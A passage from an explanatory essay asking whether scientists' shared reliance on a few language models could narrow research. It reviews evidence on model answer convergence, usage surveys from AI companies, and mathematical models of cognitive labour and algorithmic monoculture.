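# Could scientists' reliance on language models narrow the range of research?

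## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model (LLM, or language model) is a computer system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Scientists now use them to find and summarise papers, write and edit, analyse data and look for research ideas. A few systems account for most of this use.

Some researchers worry that this shared dependence will narrow science. Two chemists who would once have approached a problem differently may now get much the same advice from the same model and run much the same experiment. Each may work faster and publish more while their field investigates fewer things. The usual word for this loss of variety is homogenisation. A related term, monoculture, comes from the farming practice of growing a single crop. In research, it means that so many people rely on one tool or method that they make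 the same choices and mistakes. Other researchers expect language models to let scientists explore more than before by making reading, writing and coding easier.

### The chain of claims

Stated loosely, the worry is hard to test. It is easier to test as a chain of six claims:

1. Many researchers consult the same few models.
2. The models give similar suggestions to different people. This fails if answers depend heavily on what each person asks, or if rival models disagree.
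3. Researchers act on the suggestions, rather than reading them and going their own way.
4. The community's range of questions and framings shrinks. A framing is the way a researcher describes a problem, including which causes, comparisons and outcomes seem to matter.
5. The lost variety slows later progress, because the community settles on one approach before anyone has tried a better one (premature convergence).
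6. The loss lasts, instead of correcting itself once people notice the crowding or move to newer models.

The first four claims could all be true without any harm to science. If a model steers a thousand biologists away from weak questions and towards a good one, the range of questions shrinks but biology benefits. Whether narrowing does harm depends on how hard the problem is and how much the community still explores, and researchers use mathematical models to study these effects. Evidence is also scarcer for the later claims. Researchers can put the same question to a model a thousand times and count the distinct answers, but they can't observe the discoveries that a more varied science would have made.

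### How a language model works, and why its answers may converge

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The probabilities come from training. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a vast collection of text and adjust its internal numbers to make the token that came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it on example instructions with good answers (instruction tuning), and after that on people's judgements of which answers are better (preference training). Because the software draws tokens at random, two people who ask the same question rarely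 get the same words, though they may still get the same idea.

Different language models probably give similar answers partly because their training text overlaps. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of how chatbots judge legal questions, points to large shared collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and to the similar designs and training procedures of rival models. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues put open-ended questions to more than 70 models and found that models from different families often gave very similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases. They could not establish why, because companies keep the details of training private, but they suggested that the models may have been trained on shared data or on text written by other models.

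People's ratings are another cause. Readers tend to like text that is familiar and easy to take in. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, checked whether this taste leaks into the ratings that developers use. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had marked as equally correct, and asked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful, where "typical" means that a base model gives it a high probability. Raters did. Suppose, then, that a rating equals an answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Suppose also that training maximises the rating, with a penalty of strength β for straying from the base model. Among answers of equal quality, the trained model's probabilities come out as

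new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 favours the answers that were already more likely. If a base model gives three equally good answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and γ is 2, the trained model gives them about 78%, 20% and 2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. The effect matters most where many answers are about equally good, as is often the case when a scientist is looking for something to study.

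A language model tends to favour probable continuations even before people rate its outputs. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had base models complete metaphors. With a bare prompt, the images that Llama 3.1 produced for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, so that the text looked like the start of a chatbot's reply, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. In a separate experiment, they tried to teach Llama a less common image by adding one example, in which time is a sandwich, to its instruction-tuning data. Llama did not pick up the sandwich image, and the river still appeared in 48% of answers. It took five to seven copies of an unusual example to displace the usual metaphor.

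The study used small, freely available models and covered only five topics, none of them scientific, but its comparison between models is still useful for the second claim in the chain. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but each favoured a different image for nostalgia (a time machine, a blanket and a ghost). Switching to a rival model therefore brings new ideas on only some subjects.

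Researchers disagree about which stage of training most reduces the variety of models' answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. Fortier and colleagues found that answers were already very similar after instruction tuning and became only modestly more similar afterwards. If they are right, better ratings for preference training will not solve the problem alone. Users can recover some of the variety by asking a model for several answers with a probability attached to each. Zhang and colleagues found that this increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for a single answer.

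### Individual novelty and collective diversity

Individual novelty is how much a single idea differs from earlier work, and collective diversity is how much a community's ideas differ from one another. Individual novelty can rise even as the community's ideas become more alike.

Suppose four scientists want to know why asthma is common in one city. Working alone, they propose to study exhaust fumes, damp housing, diet, and the habits of the doctors who diagnose it, none of which is a very original idea. If existing research were a point on a map, the four ideas would be one mile away from it, to the north, south, east and west. Each scientist then consults the same language model, which suggests that a cleaning product in the city's schools may be changing the bacteria in children's lungs. All four like this more original idea and write slightly different proposals about it. On the map,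 the new proposals would be three miles east of existing research and within a few hundred yards of one another.

Every proposal is now three times as novel as the one it replaced, and a funder reading them one at a time would be pleased with all four. But nobody is studying damp or diet any more, and if the bacteria turn out to be irrelevant, all four scientists will be wrong. A study that scores each idea separately cannot detect this narrowing.

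*The convergence paradox*, a 2026 article on generative AI, brings together several related terms from the literature. Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many people rely on the same algorithm and make correlated, and sometimes collectively worse, decisions. Outcome homogenisation occurs when shared models and data make different people's results more alike. Model collapse is a narrower term for a system losing the range it once had because it learns from its own earlier output.

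### Diversity of questions, framings, methods and prose

The asthma example concerns hypotheses, but a research community can be varied in other ways. Its members may ask different questions (what causes the asthma, or whether a cheaper inhaler works). Two people with the same question may frame it differently, one treating asthma as a disease of the airways and the other as a consequence of bad housing. Researchers may also use different methods, such as hospital records, a controlled trial or interviews with parents, and they may write differently.

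These can move independently, and even in opposite directions. A biologist who has a model polish a manuscript may end up describing an original experiment in generic prose. Conversely, four proposals written in distinctive styles may all test the same hypothesis. Prose is the easiest of these to measure, which makes it tempting to treat evidence about wording as evidence about ideas.

### Embeddings and semantic distance

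To compare thousands of texts, researchers usually have a computer turn each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that gives its coordinates on a map of meaning. Texts about similar things lie close together on this map, and the semantic distance between two texts is the distance between them on it. Researchers often measure closeness with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings. A value of 1 means the same direction, and a value near 0 means that the texts have little in common. Fortier and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions and averaged the similarity over all pairs of answers to the same question. After instruction tuning, the average was above 0.7 for most questions.

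The meaning of such a number depends on the baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* used a threshold of 0.8 for convergence and took answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter baseline of paired answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, because answers to the same question share a subject, which is enough to make them similar. Some extra similarity remained when measured against this baseline, so the effect is real but smaller than it first appeared.

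The measure can also understate similarity. Llama's river metaphors all rest on one image, yet Fortier and colleagues measured an average similarity of only 0.69 among them. Embeddings are therefore probably better at detecting when many research papers share a topic than when they share a hypothesis within it.

### Who has made the argument

Nakadai, Nakawake and Shibasaki (2023) raised the concern in a two-page Nature Human Behaviour article, *AI language tools risk scientific diversity and innovation*. The best-known statement of it is *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, by Messeri and Crockett (2024), an anthropologist and a psychologist. They discuss AI in general, including systems that predict protein structures or stand in for human participants, and describe two kinds of monoculture.

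A "monoculture of knowing" arises when research drifts towards the questions and methods that AI tools suit. Messeri and Crockett give a precedent from social science. As online studies became popular, questionnaires in which people describe themselves became more common than measurements of behaviour, because questionnaires are easy to put online. This kind of narrowing does not depend on the second claim in the chain, because even if a model gave every scientist different advice, questions would still cluster if everyone chose the ones a model could help with. An analysis of 41.3 million papers shows some sign of clustering. AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*.

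A "monoculture of knowers" arises when AI tools take over work that people of varied backgrounds used to do. The tools reflect the assumptions of their developers and training data, but scientists may believe that the tools have no standpoint or that they represent every standpoint. Messeri and Crockett call this mistake the illusion of objectivity. It is one of several "illusions of understanding", in which people believe they understand more than they do. In the illusion of explanatory depth, scientists whose model predicts something accurately believe they can also explain it. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are searching every testable hypothesis when they are searching only those that AI tools can test. This last illusion could make a loss of variety persist, because scientists who think their search is already complete have little reason to widen it.

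Scientists can also defer to a model without knowing it. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) point out in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* that an AI system built into ordinary research software may determine which sources a scientist sees, and in what order, without appearing to restrict anything.

Messeri and Crockett were describing risks, and they offered little direct evidence that the narrowing had begun. They cite studies in which teams of people who think differently solved problems better and produced higher-quality patents, but a scientific community is much more loosely organised than a team. They say they do not oppose all use of AI in research, and they count routine tasks such as composing emails as possible low-risk uses. Their argument is weakened by the growing range of questions that AI suits. Crockett told Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in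 AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process* in 2024 that qualitative research was beyond AI tools "as of right now", and the more such limits recede, the weaker the pull towards a few favoured questions. Messeri and Crockett respond that better technology will not remove the risks, which come from how scientists place their trust and choose what to study.

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) deals with language models specifically and with society at large. It reviews a wide literature, though the journal labels it opinion. Sourati and colleagues argue that models favour frequent patterns over rare ones, and that the frequent patterns in the training text are themselves skewed. In one experiment they cite, researchers gave GPT-3.5 a survey of values 1,000 times, on settings meant to maximise variety.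 Its answers varied far less than people's and were closest to those of rich Western societies. Sourati and colleagues also describe a loop in which people absorb a model's habits and then write the text that trains the next model. People who don't use the models may be affected too. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike* (Grimmett), Sourati describes a pressure to sound like everyone else because the common style comes to seem more credible.

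The paper sorts the evidence into language, perspective and reasoning, which correspond roughly to prose, framing and method. Very little of that evidence concerns which questions scientists choose. The writing studies it cites cover Reddit posts, news articles and personal essays as well as academic abstracts. The paper notes that nobody has yet followed people's reasoning over years of using language models. It also accepts that some standardisation helps people coordinate.

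### The case for wider exploration

Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, set out the hope that AI will widen the range of research. In "vibe researching", a scientist supplies the question and the judgement, while AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, do most of the searching, coding and drafting. Feng and Liu argue that science already explores too little, because research is slow and expensive and scientists have to pass over promising ideas in favour of safe ones. If a preliminary study takes a week instead of a student's semester, scientists can test more of those ideas. An agent can also explain the basics of an unfamiliar field and bring together papers from machine learning, cognitive science and materials engineering that a specialist would not have thought to look for.

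Amano, Bowker and Burton-Jones (2025) observe in *AI-mediated translation presents two possible futures for academic publishing* that scientists whose first language is not English spend much more time and effort than native speakers on reading, writing and publishing papers. They imagine a future in which everyone can read, write and assess science in their own language. If models help more of those scientists take part in scientific discussion, prose may become more uniform while the range of questions grows.

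Feng and Liu also take the opposite danger seriously. They warn that agents favour well-known methods and highly cited papers, and that a researcher who relies on them may never come across relevant work in another language. Even if models give similar advice, they could still lead to wider exploration, but this depends on scientists spending the time they save on unusual ideas. The figures Feng and Liu cite do not show that they would do so. Programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 55.8% faster, and customer-support workers became 14% more productive. Both figures measure speed, and scientists could just as well use the time saved to write more papers on already popular topics.

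## What scientists ask language models to do: usage records and surveys

### How many researchers use AI

Most researchers now use AI in some form, but estimates of how often depend on who is surveyed. In a poll by the journal Nature, reported in *Scientists have a bad case of AI FOMO, Nature poll reveals*, 25% of respondents used AI tools daily, 26% weekly and 15% monthly, while 34% never used them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google and found that nearly half used AI daily.

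These figures overstate reliance on language models, because "AI" also includes other tools. A biologist who runs a protein-structure predictor every day counts as a daily user even if they never use a chatbot. Nature's respondents tended to prefer models built for specific scientific tasks to general-purpose ones, and the scientists in Google's survey used specialised models about as much as coding assistants.

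Surveys that ask about chatbots directly still find wide use, at least in the social sciences. PolicyViz (2026) reports that 84% of 322 members of an American association of public policy researchers had used a general-purpose assistant for research or policy analysis in the past year, and a third used one daily. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), 81% of 1,260 social scientists had tried chatbots in their research, mostly for writing code and editing prose, but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code by themselves.

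Use also varies with career stage and region. The Kharkiv Polytechnic Institute library's *Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Researchers from Springer Nature* summarises a publisher's survey in which 20% of early-career researchers used AI to choose a journal, compared with 10% of senior researchers. Researchers in China and India trusted and used AI much more than those in Europe and North America.

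### Reading, writing and data analysis

The most detailed account of what academics ask language models to do comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Software sorted the messages by research activity, and the team saw only the resulting categories. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. A Chinese news summary, 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), gives the shares as 28% for reading and learning and 27% for writing and communication.

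Those shares cover both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the two tools separately. In June and July 2026, reading accounted for more than 35% of scientific requests to ChatGPT, writing for more than 30%, and ideation (finding and shaping research questions and hypotheses) for 7%. Nearly 30% of Codex use was software development.

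Scientists who use rival products do more data analysis with them. In Google's study, which sampled 15 million interactions with its Gemini models, data analysis made up 42% of the scientific interactions and research communication made up 14%. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of sessions in the chat products and 48.1% in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). The companies define their categories differently, and one counts messages while another counts sessions, so small differences between their figures mean little.

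Two years earlier, researchers mostly wanted help with language. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) cites a 2024 survey of 1,711 academics worldwide in which the most common uses were translation (13.5%), proofreading (13%), and drafting and literature review (12.5% each). This help mainly affects prose. The newer uses, reading and analysis, are closer to the substance of research, so they give the models more opportunity to influence it.

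### How much of the choice of question scientists hand over

Most of the academics in OpenAI's study had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, but not often. The company's summary page, *Science at the Frontier*, reports a figure of 68%, which includes anyone who sent at least three such messages during the study.

According to 智东西, scientists asked ChatGPT for help with a specific question they supplied in about 35% of the messages about ideas. In another 36% they asked it to refine an idea they already had, and in 23% they asked it to propose research questions. The remaining 6% fitted none of these categories. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring possible directions often asked the model what to investigate, whereas those developing a specific question usually brought the question or idea themselves.

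If 7% of requests to ChatGPT concern ideas and 23% of those are for a research question, fewer than 2% of all requests are about what to study. This is somewhat reassuring, but the number of requests is a poor measure of influence. A scientist may choose a question with one request, then spend a year sending a thousand more for the code, analysis and writing that follow from it.

Ideation appeared in 4.2% of Claude sessions and 2.1% of Claude Code sessions, according to Anthropic figures reported by EconoTimes. Yet 528 scientists surveyed by the company ranked it first among research activities for its importance to results. Anthropic estimates that researchers spend 7.1% of their time on ideation, so it makes up a smaller share of their Claude use than of their time. Data analysis, by contrast, makes up a larger share of their Claude use than of their time.

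Anthropic suggested that some scientists prefer to develop their own ideas or think that current AI is not good enough at it. In a survey by the publisher Elsevier, most respondents likewise preferred to rely on their own expertise when formulating a research question and used AI mainly to find recent research, according to Cursor's *Elsevier reports*. Anthropic also suggested that ideas may come up in sessions that its software files under another task, in which case the recorded share is too low.

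A model can also influence scientists who bring their own questions. Two economists with different ideas about why rents are rising may end up framing the problem the same way, because ChatGPT advised both to treat it as a shortage of building land. AI can also affect which questions people find, since they find questions in the papers they read, and 61% of Elsevier's respondents used AI mainly to find such papers. Counting requests for ideas would miss both kinds of influence.

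The third claim in the chain is that researchers act on what a model suggests. OpenAI reports that scientists came back to ask for clarification, checking or revision after about one-third of requests. The rate was 38% for writing and 34% for research software. Within the same kind of task, it was higher for requests that called for more expertise. So scientists don't accept everything, but it is hard to conclude much more, because someone who asks nothing further may have adopted the answer, rewritten it by hand or thrown it away.

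### What researchers do with the time they save

Scientists in Google's survey estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. The 251 academics in OpenAI's study who answered its survey estimated that the same work would take about 1.9 times as long without AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts such estimates. Glynn says in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a China Science Daily article about OpenAI's study, that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse.

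Even if scientists do save these hours, it matters whether they spend them on the unusual ideas that Feng and Liu hope for. In Google's survey, researchers reported more insights that crossed fields, but also "a tilt toward safer questions". This is probably the most direct survey evidence yet on how the saved time affects which questions scientists choose. However, it reflects only their own impressions, and AI may not be the sole reason for the tilt.

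The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Analysis and computation have become faster, but physical experiments and checking have not, so ideas wait to be tested. More ideas will therefore not widen research by themselves, because the range also depends on which hypotheses get tested. A laboratory with forty candidates and money for three may well pick the ones most likely to work, and that alone could tilt research towards safer hypotheses. If its members also ask a language model to rank the forty, the ranking may narrow the field more than the original suggestions did.

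Faster computation may also change which kinds of question look attractive. According to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), researchers used Claude about twice as much as would be expected, given the time the tasks normally take, for the fifth of tasks that Anthropic rated it best at, and Claude Code about four times as much. They hardly used either for the bottom fifth, which contains most physical work. This pattern would be expected at the start of what Messeri and Crockett call a monoculture of knowing, in which research drifts towards whatever AI does well. However, the figures cover tasks within projects, and these can change without changing what is studied, as when ecologists analyse their data with Claude but still count the same birds.

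In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Schwartz (2026) describes letting Claude look for "Claude-shaped" problems, chosen to suit the model, and building a toolkit for exact calculations as a result. Claude then found uses for similar calculations in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first these connections were often correct but scientifically unremarkable, so Schwartz turned to specialists to steer the work towards questions that mattered in their fields. The project reached a wider range of subjects but used a single type of method, so it could count as evidence for either broader exploration or a monoculture of knowing.

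When OpenAI asked scientists why AI would accelerate discovery, 52% of the reasons they gave were about finishing tasks faster, 23% were about finding more promising questions, and only 14% were about exploring a wider range of questions. In mathematics and statistics, 31% of respondents thought AI could cut a ten-year discovery to under three years, compared with 10% in engineering, where more of the work is physical.

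The Decoder reports that 70% of social scientists in Anthropic's survey were more optimistic about AI's effect on their own productivity than about its effect on the social sciences as a whole. The result is consistent with a worry that AI will narrow research, but also with a worry that it will lead to too many mediocre papers.

### How concentrated use is among companies

A company's market share can't be calculated from its own logs alone. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) provides better evidence, from reviewers at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading AI conference. Of the 662 reviewers who said they had used a language model, 636 named at least one tool. ChatGPT received 53.1% of the mentions, Claude 22.6% and Gemini 15.3%. These three companies' products made up 91% of reviewers' mentions and 92% of mentions by the more senior academics who oversee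 them. Two reviewer mentions picked at random would be of the same product about 36% of the time.

Machine-learning researchers follow new models closely, and they were describing their reviewing work, so other scientists may choose different models, as the general public does. According to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of American adults have used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and only 6% Claude. But ChatGPT leads among both machine-learning researchers and the public, and it also led in the Springer Nature survey, where 83% used it to find content. Its lead among academics may grow, since OpenAI's *Science* announces free access to its best models for 200,000 researchers.

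The first claim in the chain, that many researchers consult the same few models, therefore holds up well, though researchers who use the same product may be consulting different models. ChatGPT offers several at once, and OpenAI replaces them often. How much variety this adds depends on how differently the models answer. If rival models give much the same suggestions, as Jiang and colleagues found for many open-ended questions, then a market split evenly among ten companies would offer little more variety than the present one.

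### Volunteers, company data and the missing comparison

The academics in the OpenAI study had signed up for a plan that gave them ChatGPT, so they were probably keener on it than most of their colleagues. The study's three authors all have ties to the company. Nobody read the messages, so nobody could check by hand whether the software had sorted them correctly. Anthropic counted only sessions on consumer plans, which leaves out scientists who use Claude through a university's account. The scientists it surveyed were mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences. The bias towards enthusiasts probably makes reliance on the models look more common than it is. It should matter less for the finding that people ask for help with reading, writing and analysis much more often than for ideas.

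A larger problem is that usage records have no comparison group. Suppose a geneticist asks ChatGPT for a research question and spends two years on the gene it names. The record can't show whether ChatGPT influenced that choice, because the geneticist might have chosen the same gene anyway after hearing about it at a conference. Scientists followed fashion to the same topics long before chatbots. To measure narrowing, researchers need to know what people would have studied without the model, and they can learn this only from experiments or careful comparisons of users with non-users. Liao says in 许's article that it is still unknown how many AI-generated ideas end up in published papers.

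The companies could answer part of this themselves. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few laboratories hold the data on real use, and that their published analyses often address questions they chose themselves. It describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of Claude's usage data and Anthropic collected the data for them. A similar project could take all the requests for research questions from, say, immunologists in one month and measure how often the model suggested the same hypothesis to different people. This would test the second claim on real requests, including the background that scientists supply.

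## Mathematical models of a community that shares one adviser

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use mathematical models of simplified communities to study the fifth claim in the chain, that lost variety slows later progress. These models can show under what conditions narrowing does harm, and why, but not how often real fields meet those conditions.

### Why some scientists should pursue the weaker approach

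In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force was strong enough to move the continents. Most geologists rejected continental drift, but a few, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) argued that geology was better off for having this minority, even if its members were backing the less plausible theory. A choice that makes sense for each scientist can be bad for the community if everybody makes it.

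Kitcher's main example is a group of chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which is more promising, or they can guess and build models. Suppose that n chemists using a method succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Each new chemist adds less than the one before. If there are N chemists, and at most one of the methods can work, the best number to put on the more promising method is

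n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

If 40 chemists all choose crystallography, with p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.1, their chance of success is about 49%. If 23 choose it and 17 build models, which is the split the formula gives, the chance rises to 70%. Twenty-three chemists are enough to get most of the chance of success that crystallography can provide, so the other 17 add more by building models.

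Selfish chemists may divide themselves up in much the same way. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. Chemists can then improve their chances by leaving a crowded method for a less crowded one. With the numbers above, they settle with 27 on one method and 13 on the other, and the chance that someone finds the structure is 68%. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, similarly explains the scientific custom of giving all the credit to the first discoverer as a way to spread researchers across projects to society's benefit.

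Prizes sometimes fail to spread scientists across different methods. Some methods achieve little until a critical mass of people works on them, so nobody gains by being the first to switch, and a large community can get stuck on its existing methods. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors help because they can move a whole group at once.

An adviser that recommended crystallography to all 40 chemists would push them back towards the 49% outcome. Ambitious chemists could still correct for this, but only if they could see that the others were choosing crystallography too. Scientists learn what their rivals are doing from conferences and preprints, but they can't see what a chatbot has recommended to everyone else.

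### Fast communication and premature convergence

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is. More often, scientists have to find this out by trying methods, and they may stop too soon. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives an example of four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old, well-understood one. At the start they put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who favour it test it. The new treatment is in fact better, but they each get a mildly discouraging result, one that is 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse than if it is better. When all four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 0.46. Everyone goes back to the old treatment, and because work on it reveals nothing about the new one, nobody ever discovers the mistake.

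The chance of two such unlucky results is 16%. If the optimist had not heard about the other researcher's result, their estimate would have stayed above one half and they would have run another test. In computer simulations of larger groups, Zollman found that communities arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two neighbours' results, settled on the better treatment more often than communities where everyone saw all the results, but took much longer. Among groups of six, those with denser connections were less reliable.

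Lazer and Friedman found a similar trade-off in 2007 in a model of people searching for good solutions to a complicated problem. When people frequently copied successful neighbours, the group improved quickly but explored less later on. Everyone settled on the same fairly good solution and stopped looking for a better one, whereas Zollman's researchers had misread noisy data.

Because a community has to agree eventually, Zollman, in a 2010 follow-up quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, recommends variety that lasts long enough to prevent hasty rejection but not so long that it prevents agreement. Limiting information or starting with stubborn scientists can preserve variety, but doing both preserves too much. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many other things that help groups solve problems, including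 inertia and garbled messages, work by preserving different solutions for a while.

Zollman's result about communication depends heavily on the simulation's settings. In the original simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports simulations across a much wider range of settings. For ten scientists who each treated 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage was also smaller in larger groups. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, the ring always found the better treatment and the fully connected group found it in 99.12% of runs, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the fully connected group took 20.

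Restricting communication therefore helps only when learning is hard because the group is small, the data are scarce or the options are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that even then, it is better to let scientists share everything and have some of them keep testing the less popular option. Temporary variety was still valuable in all the models they discussed.

The criticism is less reassuring about a shared adviser than about shared data. Large groups nearly always succeed in these simulations partly because every scientist starts with a random opinion, so some are bound to try the new treatment. If a language model persuaded all 100 scientists at the start that the old treatment was better, nobody would test the new one, and no amount of data about the old one would correct the error. Neither paper simulates this, but it follows from the rules of the simulations.

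### Forty groups and one suggestion

Following a shared suggestion can lower a community's chance of solving a problem. Suppose that forty research groups are looking for a way to stop a crop disease, and each has a 5% chance of trying the right approach. If they choose independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so at least one succeeds 87% of the time. If they all follow one suggestion that has a 5% chance of being right, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of success is only 5%. If twenty follow the suggestion and twenty choose for themselves, the community makes 21 independent attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^21, or about 66%.

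A better adviser improves the sum, but less than one might expect:

| How the groups choose | Suggestion right 5% of the time | Suggestion right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 87% | 87% |
| Half follow the suggestion | 66% | 71% |
| All follow the suggestion | 5% | 20% |

Any group that follows the better adviser raises its chance of being right from 5% to 20%. If all forty groups follow it, eight succeed on average, compared with two if they choose independently. But because they all follow the same suggestion, all forty succeed one time in five and none succeed the rest of the time. The farmers need only one group to succeed, which happens 87% of the time when the groups choose independently. A single suggestion followed by every group would have to be right that often to do as well.

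The community still benefits from the better adviser when only a few groups follow its advice. A suggestion with a 20% chance of being right is slightly more likely to succeed than at least one of four independent attempts, so up to four groups can follow it before the community's chance of success drops below 87%. The adviser could also spread ten unrelated suggestions evenly among the forty groups. If each had a 20% chance of being right, the chance of at least one success would be 89%. The second claim in the chain, that models give similar suggestions to different people, therefore matters as much as how good the suggestions are.

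These figures assume that each group makes one attempt, that everyone can recognise a success, and that a second group working on the same approach adds nothing. In practice, an approach may need several groups before it works, which favours concentrating groups on fewer approaches. Groups can also try again. If they get a fresh chance every year, independent groups wait on average a little over a year for a success, while groups sharing a suggestion with a 5% chance of working wait twenty years, so the shared adviser delays success but doesn't prevent it.

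The least realistic assumption is that scientists without a language model choose independently. In practice, they read the same journals and apply to the same funders. If forty groups behaved like ten independent ones, their chance of success would be 40% even without a language model. A shared adviser could still lower that figure, but there would be much less variety to lose.

### How a more accurate adviser can leave everyone worse off

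In the crop example, the adviser does harm because groups duplicate one another's work. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that harm is possible even without duplication. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. They can never hire the same person, much as two laboratories might avoid duplicating work by taking different projects from one list.

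If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it uses its own evaluator instead, and the evaluator disagrees with the algorithm about who is best, the evaluator's first choice is still available. Under the conditions Kleinberg and Raghavan set, this independent judgment helps the second firm, so an algorithm exactly as accurate as a human evaluator would be the worse option for a firm whose rival already uses it.

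At some level of accuracy, the algorithm just makes up for the lost independence. If it is any more accurate, each firm will choose it whatever the other does. But near this point, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does about equally well with the algorithm or a human evaluator. Either way, it does worse than if both firms used human evaluators, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would be better off if neither used the algorithm, yet neither has a reason to give it up. The problem disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate, because a perfect ranking would lead the firms to the two best candidates.

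This loss has a limit. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied a more general version with any number of firms and sources of advice. (This Kleinberg is Robert, and the earlier one is Jon.) In their model, the best possible total value of the people hired is never more than twice the total when each firm chooses its advice selfishly and none would gain by changing.

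The proof considers the candidates whom the firms would hire under the best arrangement. In the selfish outcome, another firm may have taken some of them before the intended firm chooses. If those taken account for at least half the value, the selfish outcome already contains that half. Otherwise, most of the value was still available to the intended firms, which could have switched to the advice they would use under the best arrangement. Since they had no reason to switch, their actual hires must together be worth at least as much as the candidates who were still available.

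Kleinberg and colleagues call this answer "rather reassuring", although it still allows a community to lose half its potential. The guarantee also requires every source of advice to be more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If there is no limit on how far sources can violate this condition, the loss is unbounded. Zhang and colleagues found a preference for typical answers in people's ratings. This preference could cause such a violation if it led a language model to rank familiar projects above better unfamiliar ones.

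### A simulated community with an AI adviser

The hiring models assume that firms choose from a fixed list. Scientists also develop their approaches gradually, revise them and learn from colleagues. Fazelpour and colleagues simulate this process with an NK landscape, a standard model of search in which N is the number of decisions to make and K is how many other decisions affect the value of each one.

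In the simulation, 100 research teams work on the same problem. A team's strategy, d, consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, so there are just over a million possible strategies. The quality, or fitness, of a strategy is

f(d) = (1/N) Σ φᵢ(dᵢ; S(dᵢ)),

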